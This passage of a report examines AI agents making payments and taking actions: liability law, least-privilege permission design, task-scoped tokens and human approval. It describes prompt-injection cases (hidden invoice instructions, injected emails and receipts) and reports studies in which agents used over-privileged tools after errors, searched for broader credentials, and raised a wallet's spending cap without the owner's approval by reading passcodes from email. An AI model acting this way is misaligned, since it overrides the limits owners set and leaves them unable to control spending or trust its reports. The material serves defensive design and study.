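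Part of the difficulty is that nobody sees the whole purchase. The table, adapted from Srivastava and Paul, shows the evidence available at each point.

| Party | Evidence from one payment | Evidence over time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its instructions, their source and its stated reasons | Changes in its reasoning; repeated plans to evade a limit | A payee address that someone changes after its decision |
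| Wallet | Amount, payee, service and retry label | Speed of spending, rising amounts, split payments | Why the agent wants to pay |
| Payment network | Whether the payment settled | Failure rates and delays | The owner's instruction and the quality of the goods |
| Seller | Its own price and what it delivered | Its prices to other buyers | The owner's limits, unless the agent reveals them |

A dishonest seller has no reason to share what it knows, so Srivastava and Paul want an outside record of each seller's prices and reliability. They prefer this because a seller could influence the record only by changing its advertised price for every buyer. A card network can do more than the blockchain network in the table because it also sees spending patterns across many merchants. Even together, all these parties could miss a seller quietly delivering lower quality unless somebody checks what arrived.

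Only the agent's owner knows what they meant to authorise, so an owner who regrets a card purchase could dispute it by claiming that the agent acted without permission. Srivastava and Paul expect such claims to become the main risk wherever buyers can reverse payments. Signed mandates, such as those in AP2, could provide evidence in these disputes.

### Unauthorised payments and authorised mistakes

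The law treats a payment the customer never agreed to differently from one the customer authorised but regrets. If a thief copies the web shop's card token and spends the money, the payment is unauthorised. If the agent renews the domain for ten years instead of one, the owner still gave it authority to pay, and the bank may have done nothing wrong. A payment made because of prompt injection has elements of both, since the owner gave the agent authority to pay but an attacker caused the payment.

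| What happened | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief pays with a stolen credential | The bank normally refunds it | The bank normally refunds it, but the customer may bear up to €50 | Federal rules usually cap a consumer's loss |
| A fraudster deceives the agent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| The agent makes a mistake without any fraud | Usually the owner pays, unless the seller gives a refund | Usually the owner pays, unless the seller gives a refund | Usually the owner pays, unless the seller gives a refund |

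Consumers in the UK and the EU can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but a shop buying for its business cannot rely on that right.

#### United Kingdom

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the agent pays.

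Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented, but the payer can consent in advance. If instructions hidden in an invoice cause an agent to make a payment, the bank could therefore argue that the agent's owner authorised it by giving the agent its job. The owner could reply that permission to pay an invoice does not cover following instructions hidden inside it.

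The other route is the refund scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster persuades a customer to transfer money. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse many such losses by consumers, charities and very small businesses. But the scheme's definition refers to deceiving "a consumer", and it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. According to RUSI, the payment may fall outside both schemes, because the first excludes authorised payments and the second may require that a person was deceived.

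A narrow permission could strengthen the owner's case. If the web shop's agent is allowed to pay only the registrar, using verified bank details, a payment to a stranger is plainly outside what the owner agreed to. An owner who lets the agent choose suppliers has a weaker case.

#### European Union

The British regulations put the EU's second Payment Services Directive into national law, so both use the same basic test of consent. Customers can lose the directive's protection if they act fraudulently or with gross negligence, and a bank might argue that giving an agent a banking password is grossly negligent.

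The directive provides no general refund for authorised payments to fraudsters. EU negotiators agreed a replacement in November 2025 under which customers could get refunds when a fraudster tricks them by posing as their bank. That wouldn't obviously help someone whose agent paid a false invoice.

#### United States

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, caps many losses from unauthorised transfers. But Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce*, a company blog post, points to an exception when a customer gives another "person" access and that person exceeds their authority. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that sharing a password with an agent can transfer the liability to the customer. Under the regulation, the exception ends once the customer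 tells the bank that the person no longer has permission, so an owner who stops trusting an agent has reason to tell the bank immediately.

Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, so a US web shop would depend more on its contract with the bank. Credit cards have separate rules. Financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

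### The banks' warning and the payment companies' response

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that shopping agents were advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections (The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The banks' report described customers as enthusiastic about agents but unsure who would protect them if an agent bought the wrong thing, spent too much or paid a fraudster. It also warned that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections.

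The banks want sellers and payment companies to know when an agent is involved, and they want more openness about how agents make decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want an auditable record of the customer's request, the authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment. Such a record would help distinguish a stolen credential from an agent's mistake, but it would not establish who pays for the mistake.

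Some large US banks have also restricted agents. Beliūnas reported in October that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were locking agents out of customers' accounts. In November, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported that JPMorgan was blocking purchases by agents whose users had given them card details. Michelle's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that major US banks have warned customers that they could have to pay for agents' mistakes. California is now examining whether banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

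Banks benefit if customers bear the loss, while payment companies gain from more purchases by agents. Payment and financial technology companies were already going ahead when the banks published their principles (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*). In August, Visa, Mastercard, the stablecoin company Rain and others formed a group of about two dozen companies to standardise authorisation and risk management (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). Days before the banks' warning, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) described new Visa and Mastercard products for managing the risks of agents, and the two companies' work with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents.

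These efforts could make disputes easier to investigate, but a well-identified agent with valid permission can still pay a fraudster. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that American Express's April 2026 launch included the first purchase protection for agents from a card network. According to the paper's timeline, the UK Treasury is expected to set out its direction on agent payments by the end of 2026, and Britain's financial regulator to publish policy statements in 2027 or 2028.

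## How to limit an agent's permissions to its task

While the law on agents' payments is unsettled, the web shop's owner can best limit a loss by limiting what the agent can do. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they wrote that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. They called this least privilege and argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error.

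Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to a program that does the same job every night. It is harder to apply to an agent, because its job changes each time and it often discovers what the job involves only after starting. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository its user can access, although summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools.

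In one reported attack, an instruction in a public repository caused an agent to publish its user's private repositories. A token that could only read one repository would have prevented this. But that token would be insufficient if the user next asked the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

Companies face a similar problem with employees and have mostly settled for giving permissions by role, so a finance clerk gets every permission that finance clerks might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that changing a person's permissions for every task took too much time and coordination. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work.

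### The intersection rule

The web shop can apply the rule that Microsoft uses for its network agents, which get only the permissions that the user, the agent's role and the current task have in common. Suppose an employee asks the agent to deploy a fix and restart the server:

```
employee may  = {read_logs, deploy_site, edit_settings, issue_refund}
agent's role  = {read_logs, deploy_site, edit_settings, restart_server}
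task needs    = {read_logs, deploy_site, restart_server}

effective permission = employee ∩ role ∩ task
                     = {read_logs, deploy_site}
```

Suppose an agent working for an employee can take an action only if the employee's permissions, the agent's role and the current task all allow it. The agent can't issue refunds, because its role doesn't include them, even though the employee can issue them. It can't edit the site's settings, because the task doesn't require it, even though the employee and the agent's role both have that permission. The agent's role allows it to restart the server, but the restart fails because the employee doesn't have that permission and has to ask a colleague who does. Without the check on the employee's permissions, the agent would be a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a user who isn't allowed to do it.

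An administrator can write down the first two sets in advance, and they rarely change. The third set has to come from the request, and something other than the agent should determine it, because prompt injection could lead the agent to ask for more permissions than the task needs.

### Where to cut permissions

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should decide separately whether to allow each tool call, instead of trusting an agent because it holds a valid credential. The tool call is one of several places where an owner can set a limit. The table shows five of them for an agent that has to email a customer the delivery date of order 1042.

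| Level | Limit for this task | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent sees "look up order" and "send email", but not "issue refund" | It can misuse the tools it sees |
| Single call | A policy gate permits one lookup and one email | A permitted call can have harmful arguments |
| Arguments | Only order 1042, and only the address on that order | The text of the email may be wrong |
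| Data returned | The delivery date and email address, without other orders or payment details | The agent keeps what it has read |
| Sub-agents | A second agent that looks up the order cannot send email | Its answer may contain injected instructions |

Hiding tools from the model prevents some dangerous calls. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a method that hides a risky tool until the agent needs it for the task and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation. An agent that only summarises an email, for example, never sees the tools for sending or deleting one. On the paper's own benchmark, this method stopped all injected calls to the risky tools that the attacks targeted, and tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern.

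The protection from hiding tools depends on where the confirmation comes from, and it failed in tests where injected text could forge the confirmation. The agent software must also reject calls to hidden tools, since a model can name a tool that isn't on its list. Once the email tool is visible, the agent can still email the wrong recipient, so the arguments need a separate check.

Limiting the data returned to an agent matters because the agent can still use what it has read after losing permission to read it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore propose labelling the whole session once sensitive data enters it. Sub-agents inherit the label, which stays until the software discards the conversation and any stored memory.

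A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a job. Surapani and colleagues point out that it may have its own instructions, memory and credentials. If the sub-agent's credential grants broader access than the main agent's, the main agent can get around its own limits by delegating tasks to the sub-agent.

### Issuing a credential for one task

The owner can enforce these limits with a credential that expires soon after the task. The most common standard for this kind of access is OAuth, which lets a program use an account on another service without the account's password. OAuth is the main method of authorising agents under MCP, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

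An issuer, a service separate from the agent, creates the credential:

1. The agent software sends the issuer proof of the user's identity, proof of the agent's identity and a description of the access it wants.
2. The issuer checks both proofs and works out the intersection of the three sets.
3. It signs a new token that names the user, the agent, the service, the permitted actions and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away.
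4. The agent software sends this token with each call. The service checks the signature, the expiry time and that the token is meant for it, and refuses any action outside the token's limits.
5. The token expires, or the issuer cancels it when the task ends. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, so the expiry time should be short.

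An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020, covers the first three steps. The software exchanges the user's token for a new one and can include a token for the agent in the request. The new token can then record that the agent is acting for the user. If it identifies only the user, the service's logs won't show which actions were the agent's.

Ordinary OAuth describes permissions with short labels called scopes. The GitHub token in the earlier example has the scope "repo", which doesn't name any particular repository. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests (2023), allows a detailed description:

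```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "site_deployment",
  "actions": ["deploy"],
  "identifier": "web-shop-live"
}]
```

A payment request can state the amount and the payee in the same way. The standard requires the issuer to reject any type of request it doesn't recognise. But the added detail helps only if the service can enforce it. A more precise request would not have limited Railway's tokens, which could not separate permission to manage domains from permission to delete volumes.

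When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the issuer can repeat the exchange and narrow the permissions again:

```
sub-agent's permission = agent's permission ∩ what the subtask needs
sub-agent's expiry     ≤ agent's expiry
```

An intersection can't contain anything missing from the original set, so delegation under this rule never adds a permission. Token Exchange doesn't guarantee this, because it lets the issuer decide what the new token allows. A token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard, services must treat that list as information only and not use it to grant access. The issuer therefore has to compare the old and new permissions itself. It also becomes a valuable target, since anyone who controls it can create tokens.

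### Whether models limit themselves

Broad permissions would matter less if models reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether 11 models did this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had six tools that could complete the task, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needed. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. An ordinary tool makes the change through the normal personnel process, while a more powerful one writes directly to the database and skips the checks.

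The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

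Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce how often it chose tools with more privileges than the task required. In one small model, such training cut a measure of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), using eight models and the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". They also tried instructing the models to follow least privilege and to retry tools of the same privilege level after an error. In the tests, each ordinary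 tool failed once and worked on the second attempt.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model for which the labels made the largest difference in percentage points.

| Help given to the model | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
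| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the choice of an over-privileged tool. The model tried each ordinary tool once and then gave up on them, although a second attempt would have worked. The instruction did more to prevent over-privileged choices, and combining it with the labels worked best on most models. Labels showing irrelevant information, such as response times, did not reduce over-privileged choices in any model.

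A low rate of over-privileged choices can also mean that the agent stops before finishing the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without help it finished only 19.9% of scenarios because it usually stopped and reported the errors. The owner of a live database might well prefer an agent that does this.

The models in both studies are older than today's best, and the rates depend on the setup. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the June study and 12.9% in October. Labels and instructions are easy enough to add that they are worthwhile, but a dishonest operator of a tool server could label its tools falsely. Even with both labels and instructions, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so something outside the model still has to enforce the limit.

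### Predicting what a task needs

In September 2026, Noyan evaluated software that uses the text of a request to work out the third set, the permissions the task needs. The test used an imaginary company with six departments, 15 permissions and 600 written tasks, each labelled with the permissions it required. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The model estimates how likely a task is to need each permission, and riskier permissions require a higher estimate to be granted. The department's role then sets an upper limit on the permissions granted.

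To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. All 15 together weigh 31.

```
reduction in exposure = weight of permissions withheld / 31
```

Limiting permissions by role alone reduced exposure by 27.9%. Adding the task prediction raised the reduction to 84.4%, but left 23 of the 100 tasks without at least one permission they needed.

These figures don't show how many attacks the system would stop. All the tasks were legitimate, and the measure counts a withheld permission as a gain even if the task needed it, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. An attacker who could change a task's description could get the software to grant too many permissions, which Noyan did not test.

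Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and on average at least 90% of the permissions granted should be correct. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples instead of training, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed. But it gave 42% of tasks at least one unnecessary permission, compared with 23% for the small model at similar settings.

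The small model took about 14 minutes to train on one modest graphics processor, and a company can run it on its own machines. The main drawback is its wrongful refusals, which leave nearly a quarter of the tasks for a person or another system to handle. An organisation that handles them by granting broad permissions again will lose much of the benefit.

### Permissions that outlast their use

Even a correctly predicted permission becomes unnecessary once the agent has finished using it. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the permissions an agent holds at each step but doesn't need for that step. In the paper's simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs one permission.

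| How long permissions last | Read | Change | Send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three from start to finish | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| From first use to the end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only during the step that needs them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has not yet used three of the six permissions in the first row and has finished with the other three. Granting permissions later removes the unused ones but not those it has finished with. The same pattern appeared in 12 longer workflows, where the totals averaged 26, 13 and 0. An agent with every permission in its field, needed or not, averaged 117.

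Yu and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt that contained an injected instruction to send another to an outsider. The model tried to send the second email in all 12 runs with this instruction. The email went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The agent completed its legitimate work in every run.

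This demonstration used one old model and one workflow, so it gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs. The researchers also told the system exactly what each step needed, which a real issuer of permissions would have to predict. If the injected instruction had arrived just before the approved message, the permission would still have been active. Checking the recipient's address would have helped in both cases.

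### Ambiguous tasks and refused work

Some requests don't contain enough information to determine the right permissions. If the web shop's owner asks the agent to "fix the checkout", the fault could be in the code, the server settings or the connection to the payment processor. Better prediction cannot fully solve this, because nobody knows where the fault is until the agent has investigated.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest giving the agent few permissions at first and letting it request more, within a limit the owner sets in advance. The design is plausible but untested. An agent fixing the checkout, for example, could start with permission only to read code and error logs. If the logs point to a server setting, the agent requests temporary permission to change it, and the permission issuer decides whether to grant it. If the owner's limit rules out deleting the customer database, the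 agent can't get permission to do so, however good its reason sounds.

Tight limits will still interrupt legitimate work, and a refusal can make an agent look for another route. The PocketOS agent searched for a token when its credential didn't match, and temporary errors led models in Yang and colleagues' study to turn to more powerful tools. The refusal message should therefore include which permission is missing and how to request it. More importantly, the agent should not be able to find a broader credential.

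The owner can also set the strictest limits where mistakes would do the most harm. Reading public product descriptions does little harm, so it is better to err towards allowing it, but towards refusing permission to delete data. Sometimes a fixed rule works better than a prediction. When Noyan simulated deciding external email permissions from a fixed list, the share of tasks lacking a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and fewer of the grants were wrong.

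### Harmless permissions that combine

An agent that can read customer orders and open web pages can send the orders to a stranger's website, and a page written by an attacker may contain instructions to do so. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". Reading orders and opening web pages are each harmless alone, so checking each permission separately would miss the risk.

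Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's issuer would refuse any request that completed this combination within one session. It would also charge more for permissions as the session came closer, drawing on a limited budget:

```
cost multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination present)
```

Permissions cost 1.5 times as much when one of the three elements is present and 3 times as much when two are. The issuer never allows all three together. The agent can see these costs and choose a cheaper route or give up a permission it no longer needs. An administrator sets the costs, which are not estimates of the probability of an attack.

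Noyan's test shows that banning combinations of permissions can block legitimate tasks. One rule removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. Without the task prediction, the rule was applied to all of the department's permissions, and it blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks. Across three departments, such rules blocked 57 tasks, 56 of which would never have used both permissions. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first, but has not tested this.

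Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one of the web shop's agents reads orders and writes a weekly summary to a shared folder, while another publishes that folder on the website. If the summary contains customers' addresses, the two agents together have published private data, though neither had permission to do so alone. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping the links between agents. Two agents are candidates for a link if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. The map includes only links whose possible impact exceeds a threshold the company sets. The company then examines what the linked agents could do together.

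Parisel's method is theoretical and deliberately cautious, so it will flag combinations that never cause harm. The owner of a shop with two or three agents could draw the map on paper.

### Hand-written rules and rules from a model

Auditors can read hand-written rules, and an attacker can't change a rule's result by rewording a request. But the rules can block permissions that a task needs. When Noyan removed the departmental exceptions, the rules blocked a predicted permission in 7 of the 100 test tasks, and six of those predictions had been correct. Someone also has to update the rules when the company's work changes.

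Rules generated by a model fit the individual task better, which explains most of the difference between 27.9% and 84.4%. But their errors are harder to foresee, and a hostile task description can influence them. If an outside provider runs the model, an update may change its decisions without warning. A company that runs its own copy can keep the same version.

Some systems use a model to write a new policy each time the agent tries to act. Noyan's software instead sets the permissions once, from the original request, so text that the agent reads later cannot influence them. A model could also draft permanent rules from a company's written policy, and a person could then check those rules, but Noyan left that for future work. The evaluation doesn't compare the approaches under attack, so it can't show which is safer.

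Hand-written rules can limit which permissions an agent may have, and a model can narrow them further for each task. This keeps most of the benefit of both the rules and the model. If the model predicts badly, the worst result is that the task is refused or the agent gets every permission the rules allow. A small organization with a few recurring jobs can write a list of permissions for each job instead of using a model.

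### Official guidance

US guidance on agents' permissions is still at an early stage. A February 2026 draft NIST paper by Booth and colleagues asks how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable", how to link an agent's identity to a person's, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It lists standards that might help, including OAuth and MCP, but sets no rules.

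The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST now plans a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents. According to the draft, the final product will be a practical guide with worked examples. The project will start with companies' own agents and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

Organisations can already use two NIST publications. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply equally to agents' tokens. On 27 October, it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a set of principles for designing systems that manage agents' identities.

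## When human approval protects and when it does not

When a task needs more than an agent's permissions allow, most agent software asks a person. The web shop's owner might have to decide whether the agent may run a command outside the sandbox, delete a database or pay $15 instead of $12. For the owner's answer to add security, four conditions have to hold:

- The owner sees the action that will actually run.
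- The owner understands its effect.
- The owner has time to refuse.
- The owner answers through a channel that neither the agent nor its intermediaries control.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two technical conditions for an approval to protect an action: someone who has taken over the agent must still be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be valid only for the exact action that runs. European payment rules already require something similar. They tie the code that approves a remote payment to the amount and the payee, both of which the customer must see, and changing either makes the code invalid.

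| Condition | Shell command | Database deletion | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the action | The prompt shows `npm test`, but not the code it starts | The request may identify the database only by a code | The screen can show the exact amount and payee |
| Understands the effect | Often impossible without reading the scripts | Depends on whether the data is live and what happens to the backups | Fairly easy, though the owner may miss a wrong domain name |
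| Has time to refuse | Only before it starts | Before it starts, or later if the provider delays deletion | Before payment; a card dispute may help later |
| Uses a separate channel | Rarely, since the prompt usually appears on the agent's machine | Yes, if the owner approves it with a login the agent cannot use | Yes, if the owner approves it in a banking app on a phone the agent cannot operate |

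Human approval works best for payments, because a few words on a phone screen describe most of what will happen. It works worst for shell commands, so the sandbox has to provide most of the protection there. For a database deletion, the approval prompt needs facts from the provider about what the deletion will affect. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system, and a prompt based on that guess would have misled the owner too.

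### Seeing an action and understanding it

An approval request can be accurate but omit information the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

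Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
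| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but it roughly doubled the decision time. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, so these people probably expected trouble more than a shop owner would. The consequence statement also depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would have had no accurate statement for the rest.

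The protection also depends on who writes the description that the reviewer sees. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models review an email with a recipient the user had not asked for. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the recipient, but refused it when trusted software built the screen from the tool call itself. Across all attacks in the test, the trusted screen raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The test did not include people, who may read less carefully than a model.

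Most coding agents show much less than this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt in commercial products is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

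### What the 93% figure shows

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It cites this figure as a reason to let a classifier answer most prompts instead of the user, and gives no sample size or breakdown by risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%.

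Neither figure proves that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A test of whether users are careful would have to measure how they respond to the dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested whether human approval stops dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who were working on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

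The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than the web shop's owner would be. Anthropic also had a product decision to defend. Still, the test is much better evidence of inattention than the 93% figure, because it measured how people responded to a command they should have refused.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

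Developers who review code carefully do not always take the same care when approving an agent's actions. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers of safety-critical systems reported doing this more than other developers for six of the seven types of action. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

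Agent software can make the problem worse. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven agent programs they measured limited how many approval requests an agent could make in one run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

### When the agent can answer for the owner

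Even an attentive owner gives no protection if the agent can approve its own request. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-HITL* with stablecoin wallets from the payment company Circle. The owner sets spending caps for the agent, and Circle confirms any change to a cap with a one-time passcode sent by email.

The researchers gave ten models a wallet and access to the owner's email, as many personal assistants have. They asked each model to pay invoices that exceeded the daily cap and ran the task 20 times per model. Nobody attacked the agents. Their instructions were to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints.

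Nine of the ten models raised the daily payment cap without the owner's approval in at least one run. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap from one cent to $5 so it could pay three cents of invoices, then told the user it had raised it. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to raise the cap. It paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices.

These figures, from the October 2026 version of the paper, count models, not runs, so they don't mean that agents broke the limit nine times out of ten. The task also told the agents that they were working unsupervised, which may have encouraged them to break it. Even rare failures are a problem, because an owner who tries a model only a few times may wrongly conclude that it respects the limit. Opus 5.5 never broke the limit in 20 runs, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. More capable models were not reliably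 better at respecting the limit.

The researchers also tested hostile email. When asked only to summarise the inbox, five of the ten models raised the cap and paid a stranger posing as the owner.

Circle received a report of the unprompted cap increases and the other results on 22 September. It now tells users to enter the passcode themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the user to keep the agent out of the inbox, and an agent might still find a saved login.

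Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that a better passcode would not solve the problem. If everything that passes between the owner and the service goes through a computer the agent controls, that computer can imitate the owner, and the service cannot tell the difference. The owner needs a trusted device outside the agent's control, with two protected connections:

```
owner – device:    the agent cannot forge the owner's answer,
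                   or cannot read what the device shows the owner
device – service:  the agent cannot forge the device's messages,
                   or cannot read what the service sends the device
```

Several common approval methods fail this test. Passcodes sent by text message or email can arrive where the agent can read them. A basic security key has no screen, so pressing it proves that the owner approved something but doesn't prove which action they approved. A hardware wallet with its own screen can pass if it runs suitable software, and a phone app can pass if the service can verify that the app and the phone's operating system are genuine. Countersign, a research app of this kind, displays the action and signs it only after a fingerprint or similar check.

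The web shop's owner can apply the same principle with ordinary tools: approving payments in a banking app on a phone, and approving cloud changes with a login that isn't saved on the laptop. The phone should not copy messages containing passcodes to the laptop. These measures don't ensure that the owner reads the screen, a problem that Breckenridge and colleagues do not address.

### When a review costs more than the payment

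Fraud detectors can refer suspicious payments to a person, but many of the payments agents make are tiny. The median in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007. They assume that a human review costs $1:

```
cost of review / median payment = $1.00 / $0.007 ≈ 143
```

One review therefore costs as much as 143 typical payments. The $1 is an assumption, but a lower figure leads to the same conclusion. The volunteers who saw the consequence statement in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At $30 an hour, each decision would cost about 28 cents, or 40 times the median payment.

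Srivastava and Paul also calculated, for larger payments, the total cost of running their detectors, including reviews and missed fraud. They kept the detectors' accuracy and the $1 cost of each review the same.

| Median payment | Total cost as a multiple of the payments protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5.00 | 0.22 |

The cost of review matches the value of the payments at a median of around five cents. A $1 review would add about 8% to the web shop's $12 annual renewal, which the owner could easily accept. For payments of a cent or less, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing the agent itself once enough evidence has built up against it.

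### Approving actions, budgets, plans or irreversible steps

The owner doesn't have to approve every action to keep control.

| What the owner approves | Suits | Suits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Rare, large payments; unusual changes to the live site | Coding sessions with dozens of commands |
| A budget | Many small purchases | A single purchase where the choice of seller or item matters most |
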